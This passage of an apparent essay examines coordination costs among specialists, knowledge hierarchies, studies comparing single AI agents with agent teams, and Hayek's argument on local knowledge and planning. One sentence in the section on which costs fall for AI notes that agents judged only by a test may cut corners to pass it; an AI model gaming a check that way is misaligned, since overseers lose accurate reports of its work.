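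The disruption spread along supply chains to the stricken firms' suppliers and customers, and to firms that had no direct dealings with the disaster area. An earlier version of the study found that when firms in the area went out of business, sales growth fell among their suppliers and customers elsewhere, and among customers two and three steps away. With these effects included, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the earthquake and its aftermath reduced Japan's real GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points.

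Pichler and colleagues cite related work that used several million Japanese supply links to estimate the damage from a future earthquake. If one of magnitude 8 or more struck the Tōkai region, the estimated chance of a 2.2 per cent recession in Japan was more than 10 per cent. Such an estimate needs a map of the links between firms, because a table of trade between whole industries does not show which firms depend on which.

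The earthquake is convincing evidence that firms could not quickly replace their partners, but much weaker evidence that know-how lay in the links between them. A car factory that runs out of a part has to stop, even if its engineers know how to make cars and its relationship with the supplier is nothing special. Another firm may also know how to make the part but have no spare capacity. The earlier version of the study found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships, which suggests that many links could be replaced at some cost and delay.

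A better test would follow a firm that switches to a new supplier for the same part, made to the same specification. If the firm and its old supplier knew nothing useful about each other beyond the specification, production should return to normal as soon as enough parts arrive. If they had learned things that no specification contained, such as which small defects mattered and whom to call about them, the buyer would have more faults and delays until it and the new supplier had learned them too. Records of defects and delivery times from before and after the switch could distinguish these cases. Sales figures couldn't, and neither could VAT records, which show what firms paid each other but not how many parts they sent back.

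The answer matters for a newcomer trying to take over the work of an existing economy. If the links are only a directory, a newcomer with every specialist's know-how could compile a new one, although with billions of links this would be a huge task. If firms and colleagues also hold know-how about particular partners, the newcomer would lose that know-how whenever it replaced the partners, even if it had copied everything each specialist knew. It would then have to learn about the new partners by working with them.

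## The cost of coordinating specialists, human and artificial

When specialists divide work, somebody has to explain each job, hand it over, check the result and settle disagreements, and colleagues and firms first have to learn about one another. If this effort grows faster than the gain from narrower skills, it limits how finely a society can divide its know-how, however many people it has. Teams of AI systems could face the same limit, although their coordination effort may differ from people's.

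### When another specialist stops paying

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limits the division of labour. A village, for example, can't keep a full-time locksmith busy. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) argue that the cost of coordinating specialists limits the division of labour more often than market size does.

In their model, a product needs many tasks, and a shortfall in any one of them holds back the whole. A team of *n* identical workers shares the tasks equally. Workers divide their time between learning skills and using them, so someone with fewer tasks can learn each one better. Before any coordination costs, output per worker is

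*A* × *H*^γ × *n*^θ

Here *H* is general knowledge, which makes training more productive, θ measures how much extra training adds, and *A* and γ are constants. Output per worker keeps rising with *n*, so the best team would include everyone in the market. Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost per worker that also rises with *n*. The best team size is the one at which another member would add as much to the cost per worker as to output per worker.

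Suppose, for illustration, that θ is one half, *A* × *H*^γ is 10, and each worker loses λ of output for every member of the team. Output per worker is then 10√*n* − λ*n*. An extra member raises the first term by about 5/√*n* and the second by λ, so output per worker is highest when the team has (5/λ)² members.

| Cost per member (λ) | Best team size | Output per worker before coordination | Coordination cost per worker | Output per worker after coordination |
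|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

With λ at 1, coordination would use up the whole output of a team of 100. Halving λ makes the best team four times as large and doubles what each worker produces. It also doubles the output each worker uses on coordination, because teams divide the work further when coordination is easier. Coordination takes half of the output in every row. A society that gets better at coordinating specialists might therefore use no less output on coordination than before.

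More general knowledge also makes the best team larger. With λ at 1, doubling the 10 to 20 raises the best size from 25 to 100. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialists probably made up no more than 15 per cent of physicians in the nineteenth century, but over 75 per cent of American physicians in recent years. They also note that American physicians are much more specialised than those in Canada and Western Europe, where doctors presumably know much the same medicine, so the explanation is incomplete.

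The most important assumption is that the cost per worker keeps rising as the team grows. That cost would be λ*n* if every member had to deal with every other. If it stopped rising at some size, the best team would again be the whole market. Standard parts, company rules, managers and prices can be seen as ways to spare specialists from dealing with everyone else.

Some of the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy list come from conflicting interests. Each member of a large team gets a small share of the output, so they have more reason to shirk, and someone who controls an essential task can hold out for better terms. Others come from misunderstandings and breakdowns, which become more likely as the number of separate specialists grows. Trust and enforceable contracts reduce all of these costs. A team can span many firms. For example, the company that supplies General Motors with car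 doors is part of the team that makes its cars.

Most paediatricians, for example, do not specialise in one childhood disease, though they would learn more about it if they did, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Paediatricians do specialise in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer. Historians similarly avoid specialising in periods of a few years, because they would constantly need to consult the people who study the years before and after.

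These examples are persuasive, but Becker and Murphy don't measure any coordination cost, so one could explain any amount of specialisation by assuming a cost that fits. The theory is most useful for predicting how specialisation will change when something clearly raises or lowers the cost of coordination.

### Passing hard problems upward

A hierarchy is one way to stop the coordination cost per worker from rising. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled firms in which workers deal with common problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described a similar practice in 1924, writing that routine details never reached him and his colleagues.

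Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version with two layers. Someone with knowledge *z*, a number between 0 and 1, can solve a share *z* of all problems. Each worker takes on one problem and asks a more knowledgeable solver for help if it proves too hard. Each question takes up a share *h* of the solver's time, even when the solver doesn't know the answer either. One solver can therefore support

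1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers. If the workers can solve 80 per cent of problems and each question takes a tenth of the solver's time, the solver can support 50 of them. With a solver who knows 95 per cent, the 51 people solve 47.5 problems, 16 per cent more than if they all worked alone. If each question takes half of the solver's time, the team shrinks to 11 and the gain to 6 per cent.

The firm can then grow by adding more solvers with their own workers, and the cost per worker stays the same. This works only because each problem is separate and the workers never need to consult one another. Making an aircraft is closer to Becker and Murphy's case, since the wing has to fit the fuselage and their designers must talk to each other.

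In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises the lawyers' output by at least 30 per cent. The estimate depends on their model of knowledge hierarchies being roughly right, though the lawyers' earnings and assignments generally matched its predictions.

### AI as worker and AI as solver

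Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. All the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many as their computing power allows. There are more agents than people could supervise or consult, so some work alone, and the price of using an agent therefore equals what it produces alone.

The effect depends on how much the agents know compared with people. If they know about as much as the people who were workers before, firms use them as workers. The most knowledgeable people then switch to supervising agents, and some former workers replace them in helping human workers with hard problems. The remaining human workers produce less because the people helping them know less than before. If the agents know about as much as the people who used to solve the hard problems, the least knowledgeable people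 get help from agents and become more productive, and some of the former problem solvers go back to routine work.

Total output rises in both cases. The most knowledgeable people also gain in both, as long as a few problems remain that AI can't solve and helping others takes fairly little time. If firms can use AI only to answer questions, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but total output is lower than it would be without that limit because some computing power goes unused.

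A human supervisor adds value only by knowing more than the agents. Suppose agents can solve 85 per cent of problems and a person can solve 95 per cent, with *h* at one half. The person can supervise about 13 agents, and together they solve 12.7 problems. After the 11.3 cost of using the agents, the person keeps 1.3, compared with 0.95 from working alone. If the agents could also solve 95 per cent, the supervisor would add nothing.

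In this model, no firm uses AI as both worker and solver, because identical copies can solve only the same problems. This result assumes that knowledge lies on a single scale and that an agent either can or cannot solve a given problem. In practice, a copy with more time, a better tool or different documents may succeed where another failed, and a fresh copy may notice a mistake that the first one missed.

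*The Turing Valley* (2024) models AI as knowing more than people about one kind of thing and less about another, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. The same mathematics applies to two types of AI model with different strengths. On this account, an AI team needs members that know different things. An AI company could arrange this by training models differently or by giving copies of the same model different experience.

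Faster AI agents don't necessarily need fewer supervisors. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that current models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, but *h* is measured against the time a worker spends on one task. If workers and solvers both become ten times as fast, each solver can still support the same number of workers. If only the workers speed up and a person remains the solver, questions arrive ten times as often, and the 13 agents in the example would need ten supervisors.

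### One agent against a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared single AI agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same instructions and tools, and roughly the same total computing budget. Otherwise, a team might do better only because it used more computing power.

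They tried four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinating agent that divided up the work and checked the results. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for a single agent and two kinds of team.

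| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Teams helped most with financial analysis because agents could work on separate parts at once. One read regulatory news, another read company filings, and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't study any of them deeply enough.

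In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, though all of them could already see it, and a third did the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step job. Even the best team, the hybrid, scored only 35 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the single agent.

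Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, working in a team lowered scores by 0.3 per cent, but the results ranged from a gain of 81 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent. Financial analysis and Minecraft were about equally difficult on the researchers' scale. Whether the agents could do parts of a task at the same time mattered more than how difficult the task was.

Teams also used far more turns of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 on average, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which total turns grow roughly as the 1.7th power of team size. Turns per agent therefore grow roughly as the 0.7th power, a little slower than in the λ*n* example but faster than its √*n* gain. The curve gives about 157 turns in total for a team of 10 and about 400 per agent for a team of 1,000. Kim and colleagues fitted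 it to very small teams, so the last figure isn't a forecast, but it suggests that a large project can't let everyone talk to everyone.

The researchers also varied the team size, using two Google models. With the weaker model, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. With the stronger one, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five.

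### How far the comparison can be trusted

The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each combination covered only 20 problems. The margin of error on a single score is around 20 percentage points, so the difference between 52 and 51 is not meaningful, but the overall pattern across eight models is more reliable.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. They report that the rule fitted 94 per cent of 16 later cases. But decentralised teams scored 66 per cent on the office tasks, against 63 for a single agent, and centralised teams did worse on the command-line tasks than a single agent, which scored 34.

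The statistical support for the rule is weaker than Kim and colleagues claim. When they accounted for results from the same set of tasks being similar, the single agent's score still predicted performance, but this only shows that tasks easy for one agent also tend to be easy for a team. The evidence that extra agents help less as that score rises did not pass the same test.

They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The independent teams were also an unusually weak kind of team, since nobody compared their answers or took a vote.

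The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it also means that every message leaves less for reasoning. Someone willing to use more computing power could let each agent think for as long as it would have alone and add the messages on top. That might recover some of the losses, though probably not the ones that come from dividing a job that has no separate parts.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results could change with better ones, which might coordinate better or might do so well alone that a team adds little. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher in every arrangement, and they cite other research in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved.

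### Who should be the manager?

Kim and colleagues tested centralised teams that combined strong and weak models from the same company on the web tasks. For all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This suggests that AI teams differ from knowledge hierarchies, in which the person who knows most belongs at the top.

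This is probably because the two kinds of manager do different jobs. In the economists' model, workers try first and the expert sees only the problems they can't solve. The coordinator in the experiment divided up the work before anyone had tried it and then handled every result. A strong model in that position spends its effort on routine administration, which a knowledge hierarchy is meant to prevent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a weak agent and a strong one would do better together than either alone if the weak one passed on only the hard cases.

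Mixing models produced little of the gain that *The Turing Valley* describes. In 13 mixed teams, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than similar teams made up only of the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member. But these were general-purpose models that probably had much the same knowledge, though some had more of it. A chemist and a lawyer have different kinds of knowledge, and the nearest AI equivalent would be a team of models with separate specialist training.

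### What goes wrong between agents

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how AI teams fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they used a language model to label failures in 1,642 records of work from seven systems, sorting them into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups these types form. System design failures include breaking the task's instructions or lacking a rule for when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring what another agent said or drifting away from the task. Verification failures include checking the result badly or not at all.

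*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a version based on more than 200 records, 42 per cent of failures were in the design group, 37 per cent in misalignment between agents and 21 per cent in verification. These shares don't measure how often teams fail or how much of the trouble comes from working in a team. A single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a check, so only the misalignment failures clearly require more than one agent.

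Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not fix these failures, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They reason that even an organisation of very capable people can fail if it is badly structured. They are probably right about some failures, such as a missing rule for when to stop. But a more capable agent might notice that the rule was missing and ask for one, so the study can't settle how much a better model would help.

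*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes using several agents for each small step and accepting the answer they agree on. Like Kremer's second pilot, the extra agents help much less if they make the same mistakes, as copies of one model tend to. Kim and colleagues found only a small benefit from several agents doing the same work, and teams whose agents overlapped very heavily succeeded slightly less often.

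Discussion can also make a team worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents had to estimate probabilities. In one, a minority had the right answer but gave it up after the other agents criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Human committees are prone to both faults, but a few cases can't show how common the faults are among agents.

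Other failures appear when agents work for different people and can't see one another's information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists some that have no equivalent in Cemri's study, where the agents shared a workspace. In one, a team includes an agent with the right capability, but the others never discover it. In the radio assembly experiments, a few lines of writing could solve this problem of learning who knows what. Written descriptions may be less reliable for agents, since the list also includes cases in which the wording determines whom an agent finds.

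### Software that can be run

Large numbers of agents can work together most easily on software, because a computer can run the result. Translating an existing program into a new programming language suits them especially well. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so the task needs much less explanation. Automatic tests can check each piece, and agents can often translate different files at the same time.

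The tests matter more as the project grows. If a project needs 1,000 separate changes and agents get each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is about 0.004 per cent. If tests catch 95 per cent of the faulty changes and agents redo those until they pass, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. This improvement does not require the agents to be more skilled or to consult one another.

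Such tests only find the faults that somebody thought to test for. A translated program can give the right answers but run slowly, leak private data or be too confusing to maintain. The separate pieces can also pass their own tests but fail when combined. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes the general point that interactions can cause failures even when every component works as designed, so somebody has to check the whole system as well as its parts.

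The number of agents on a project is a poor measure of how well they coordinate, because thousands of them may be doing the same job on different files. The size of Ford's workforce, 100,000 people, was likewise a poor measure of how much the company knew. It is more useful to know how many people wrote the tests, resolved conflicts between changes and decided when to stop, and how much time they spent doing so. A count of faults is better evidence if it comes from an outside team that runs the finished program on new tests, because a company reporting on a project done with its own models has a reason to choose a successful one.

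In each test that Kim and colleagues ran, agents instead had to repair a fault in existing software, which is often a job for one agent, and using teams brought no gain. This is compatible with large gains on a project that has thousands of separable parts. We could learn little from either result about work whose faults take longer to appear.

### Which costs fall for AI

AI changes the reason for specialising as well as the cost. In Becker and Murphy's model, workers specialise because each has to spend their own time learning. Copies of a trained AI model do not, so none of them has to give up one skill to acquire another. AI agents still have a reason to divide a large job, because they can finish sooner and each can keep only a limited amount of material in view. But they may need fewer specialists for the same product, and so fewer handovers.

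Conflicts of interest should also cause fewer problems among copies that work for one owner, because they have no wages to bargain over and no separate share of the output. They can still cut corners where nobody checks, since an agent judged only by a test may find an easier way to pass it than doing the work properly. Agents that work for different owners again have reasons to bargain and keep secrets.

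Handing over work remains inefficient. A single agent has its whole history of work available, while a team has to condense that history into messages, which loses some of the information. A good coordinator can partly make up for this. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents in centralised teams overlooked earlier facts in about 8 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for single agents. Hybrid teams had more complicated rules and failed at coordination in 12 per cent of cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to one another, which could make handovers much more efficient.

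The cost of specifying a task and checking the result is the hardest to remove. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls it a packaging cost, which also includes supplying the right data and making the result safe to pay for. If an AI agent would produce 0.8 from a well-defined task and packaging it costs 0.3, 0.5 is left to pay for the computing. If packaging costs 0.8 or more, nobody has a reason to create the task, however many agents are available.

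Garicano's example is radiology. By 2017 some AI models outperformed radiologists on some image-reading tests, but demand for radiologists has since reached a record high. Patients and hospitals vary more than the tests did, and somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Some of this coordination cost comes from law and habit and could change, and a machine could also take over more of the checking.

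How much an AI collective could take over depends on how quickly mistakes show up. When a program crashes, the mistake shows up at once, and an agent can try again a minute later at almost no cost. A bad weld may hold for years before it breaks, and a new alloy may need months of testing. More agents would not shorten that wait, but they could prepare more samples to test at the same time if they had the laboratories and the metal.

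## Knowledge of local circumstances, prices and central planning

A welder's skill lasts for years, but much of what a welding shop needs to know on a given morning, such as which machine is free and whether the steel has arrived, is out of date by evening. Anyone in the shop can learn these facts without training, so they are not know-how, but without them the shop can't make good use of its welders' skill.

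Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called local knowledge "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing of a machine that is not fully used, knowing of a surplus stock to draw on when deliveries stop, and the knowledge of a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers. The shipper may know no more about ships in general than his rivals, but he knows which ones currently have room. Hayek thought such knowledge was as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

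Productive know-how and knowledge of local circumstances overlap. A farmer may know that one corner of a field drains badly, which is a fact about a place but stays true for decades. Still, copying every farmer's skill would not show anyone which fields flooded last night.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek was writing in a dispute about socialism. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership of factories and machines, no real market prices for them could form, so planners could not tell which uses were wasteful. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and revise them whenever it saw a shortage or a surplus. Hayek's answer has six steps:

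1. If one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding their best use would be a problem of pure logic.
2. Nobody has all this knowledge. Individuals hold it in scattered pieces, which are incomplete and often contradict one another.
3. A body of experts might command the scientific part. Only the people on the spot know the local circumstances, and others benefit only if those people make the decisions or actively cooperate.
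4. Circumstances keep changing. Goods keep flowing because someone makes new arrangements every day, as when B steps in after A fails to deliver.
5. Statistics omit these facts, because producing a total means lumping together things that differ in location and quality.
6. The person on the spot should therefore decide. That person also needs to know how the rest of the economy has changed, and prices provide this in a very short form.

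Hayek gives the example of tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and people who use tin start to use it more sparingly without knowing what happened. Makers of substitutes get more orders, and so do their suppliers.

In a hypothetical case, three factories each use 100 tonnes of tin, and the supply falls by 30 tonnes. The first can replace tin at an extra cost of $5,000 a tonne, the second at $20,000 and the third at $50,000. A planner who doesn't know these figures and cuts each factory's supply by 10 tonnes adds $750,000 to their total costs. If the price of tin instead rises by slightly more than $5,000 a tonne, the first factory saves all 30 tonnes at a cost of $150,000, and the other two use as much tin as before.

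Hayek grants that a planner with all the facts could work out the plan, so faster computers would not answer his objection. Lange missed this when he suggested in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations in less than half a second. Hayek also thought that even a single mind with all the data would need to attach a number to each scarce resource, to avoid recalculating everything after each small change. So a computerised planner would probably still use something like prices, but it would calculate them itself.

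The harder difficulty is that some of the facts don't exist yet. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) points out that firms that use tin don't know how much they could save until a shortage forces them to experiment. The first factory may discover its $5,000 method only because the price rose, so a planner who asked in advance would have got a guess.

Part of Hayek's case is weaker. Angry Bear's *Hayek on The Use of Knowledge in Society* objects that he explains why markets are useful more clearly than why planning must fail, and that his argument against planning rests mainly on planners adjusting too slowly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates the problem of collecting knowledge from the problem of reaction time. Machines might solve the reaction-time problem. If 10,000 sites each sent 1,000 updated facts an hour, a central system would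 receive about 2,800 a second, a small load for a modern database.

### Who should decide in a chain of cafés?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, of Harvard's Society of Fellows, argue that AI could remove much of the advantage of leaving decisions to people on the spot. They consider AI systems that can do all the cognitive work people can do. They model who should own and control the parts of a business, such as a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers.

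Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café's ovens and premises decides what they leave out. Each party first chooses how much effort to invest, such as the time a manager spends learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They later split the proceeds according to how much each of them adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined the business. A manager who owns her café still has the ovens and premises if talks with headquarters fail, so she keeps more of what her effort produces and invests more effort.

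Central ownership has a different advantage, because headquarters can make the two cafés' decisions fit together. Let λ be the factor by which this raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. In the averaging, the case in which she bargains with headquarters alone has a weight of one sixth, and the case in which she works alone has a weight of one half. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

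λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certainly better when this condition holds and may be better even when it doesn't. If a manager could obtain 20 per cent of the value on her own, coordination must raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent to meet the condition.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge by assuming that each café's ovens are useless without knowledge of that café, which at first only its manager can have. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it gains nothing from also owning the other café's ovens, so coordination adds no benefit to that part of the bargain. Under these assumptions, local ownership is always better.

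AI changes this result in two ways. First, it can turn local knowledge into records that headquarters can own. Companies can digitise old paperwork, train models on recordings of skilled workers and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but sales data can now give Walmart's headquarters the advantage. Once headquarters has both the knowledge and the ovens, the condition above applies again.

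The second way is that AI lets headquarters deal with more information at once. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI models that can read a thousand pages at a time and look up the rest increase *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

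### Evidence from shops

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Most of the early evidence comes from American retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

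The four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982, but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than employees.

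The shop systems are good evidence that headquarters will take over decisions once it can see the facts. The concentration figures are weaker evidence, because large chains also have cheaper supplies and better access to finance, and a large firm can still leave many decisions to its branches. Nearly all of these changes happened before modern AI. Anthropic's Project Vend tested AI more directly by having a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop didn't make a profit, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a future version doing much better.

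Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local. AI has little data on rare cases, and a vehicle on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Even AI agents would face events their contracts didn't cover and might need authority to act on their own. Laws may also reserve some decisions for people. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

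### Whose knowledge gets written down?

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb's published discussion of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the local owner often follows a manual, while the expertise in marketing and supply chains is at head office. If AI makes that expertise widely available, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their reasoning can also support decentralization, but they think coordination will still favour centralization where decisions depend heavily on one another.

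So in the model, the direction of AI's effect depends on how much coordination adds, whose knowledge AI captures and who can afford the AI. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one business supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. His doubt is reasonable, since the café chain still buys its flour and hires its staff at market prices.

The model also leaves out the work of making records usable. In the essay *Context Engineering*, cpwalker, who works in legal AI, objects that the model treats knowledge as either entirely stuck in someone's head or entirely available to headquarters, as if moving it took no work and lost nothing. The essay describes a start-up that accepted risky contract terms for three years in order to grow. An AI system that learned from all the company's contracts would treat those terms as normal unless someone who knew the history marked them as exceptions.

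A company could train a model on its experts' judgement, but cpwalker replies that what the model learns is fixed when training ends, while local facts keep changing. This objection is stronger against relying on a model's weights than against using AI in general, because an agent can look up current stock levels without retraining. But someone or something still has to notice and record the changes.

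### Facts that people create or conceal

Written records also can't include what nobody has tried. The MIT economist Acemoglu (2023) stresses that Hayek was concerned with how information is created as much as with how it is used. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. Part of the demand arose because people could now buy one.

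This is a strong argument against a planner who only collects data, but a weaker one against an AI system that can also launch a product or try a cheaper material and see what happens. Morita himself overruled his colleagues from the top of a large company, so his example doesn't show that only a dispersed economy can make such discoveries. But separate firms can back ideas that one decision-maker would have rejected, and a single AI system would have to allow trials that it expected to fail.

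*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) shows how easily a simulation can leave out this difficulty. A computer planner and a simulated market ran the same invented economies of 150 industries. On a measure that combined shortages, inequality and other losses, the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. But the planner had the full table of what each industry needs from the others, which the simulated firms never used, and in a typical run about 41 per cent of industries had no firm. Neither the planner nor the firms could invent a new product. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these limitations and does not claim that planning is better.

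People may also have reasons to hide what they know. If a planner asks the three tin-using factories how much it would cost to save a tonne, each has a reason to exaggerate so that the cut falls on the others. Under a market price, a factory that pretends it can't save tin has to pay more for the tin it keeps using, though sellers can still bluff in negotiations.

People have more reason to hide information when they fear how the planner will use it. Acemoglu notes that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened even though Stalin had enough information, which he used to take as much grain as possible. *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, an essay on the pro-market website Human Progress, adds that entrepreneurs who expect expropriation invest less or leave, and consumers hoard, so the planner's data become less reliable. Better computing doesn't remove these incentives.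 Better sensors may make hiding harder, but people can still stop producing whatever the planner would take.

### A factory that reports everything

A factory in which every machine reports to one AI system is a favourable case for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. A press on its own produces very little, so α is close to zero, and the machines' schedules depend heavily on one another, so λ is probably large. The system can detect an idle press and send it work within seconds, without waiting for a foreman to notice. The table sorts some facts the factory needs by whether the machines' reports would supply them.

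| Fact | Do the machines' reports supply it? | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A press is idle | Yes | – |
| A bearing is wearing out | Only if a sensor can detect it | A worker who hears the noise |
| Tomorrow's steel will arrive late | No | The supplier, if it shares the news |
| The lowest price the supplier would accept | No | Offers from rival suppliers |
| A cheaper alloy would work | No, because nobody knows yet | A trial |
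| Customers would buy a new product | No, because nobody knows yet | Putting it on sale |

The second row draws on a point in the Cosmos Institute's essay, that data reflect earlier decisions about what was worth recording. A system with cameras, microphones and robots could correct many of those decisions itself, though often only after something had gone wrong. It could also run trials, such as testing a different setting on each of 40 presses overnight. It would quickly learn which settings produce parts that are good when made, but not which parts will crack in five years.

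The late delivery and the supplier's lowest price are harder to learn, because other people know them and can keep them secret. Hayek wrote that even a large, highly mechanised plant keeps going largely because it can draw on its surroundings for unexpected needs, from tiles for its roof to stationery for its forms. The factory's owner could learn both facts by buying the steel supplier and connecting its machines too, but the steelworks has suppliers of its own, and the owner would face the same problem with them. The owner would also face the difficulties Ford had in running everything himself.

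### A collective with an agent at every site

Hayek argues against sending every decision to one place, and a collective of AI agents would not have to do that. An agent at each site could learn the local facts and act on them at once, much as his "man on the spot" does. The agents could start with the same know-how, so a site would not need its own expert on every machine, and they would differ mainly in what they had seen that day.

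These agents would still have to learn how the rest of the economy had changed. Sending every observation to every other agent would be wasteful, but a shared list of internal prices could give them much of the information they need, as market prices do for Hayek's tin users. If the agents had the same goal, they would have no reason to lie to one another about how much tin they could save. This advantage over a planner who depends on reports from rival factories would disappear if the agents belonged to different owners, or if the collective judged each agent by its own site's results.

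Rival AI systems would bring back part of the original problem. Robson and Tosi, in a reply to Acemoglu on a University at Buffalo website, argue that planning would be impossible for an AI because it would have to model every other AI, including how each models the rest. The argument seems too strong, because traders already do business without modelling everyone else in the market. But it is a good reason to expect AI systems with different owners to trade at prices rather than follow one plan.

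The dispersal of local knowledge is therefore a serious limit on a single central AI system, but not much of a limit on a collective that can observe and act wherever the facts arise. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's essay points out that such a collective could also be far more centralised than today's economy without planning everything. It would still lack facts from places where it has no agents or sensors, and facts that people choose not to share. It would have to buy these, infer them or do without. It could not stockpile them, because facts such as which machines are idle soon go out of date.

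## Whether an AI collective could hold the know-how of many specialists

An AI collective with an agent at every machine in a steelworks could know which furnaces were free and still not know how to make good steel. Sceptics think AI systems would take a long time to learn that, for the following reasons:

1. Modern industry needs more know-how than any one mind can hold.
2. Much of this know-how is unwritten.
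3. People gain the unwritten part through practice, in the places where they work.
4. AI systems learn mostly from written records, so they will lack much of industry's know-how for a long time.

Statements 1 to 3 describe people fairly well, but the conclusion about AI follows only if AI systems have the same limits as people and can't learn from anything except writing.

### More know-how than one mind can hold

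One person can hold only a limited amount of know-how, a personbyte, partly because people start from nothing and forget skills they don't use. Copies of an AI model start with the model's skills and keep them without practice, but they can lose skills when developers train them on something new, because the new training changes the weights that store the old skills.

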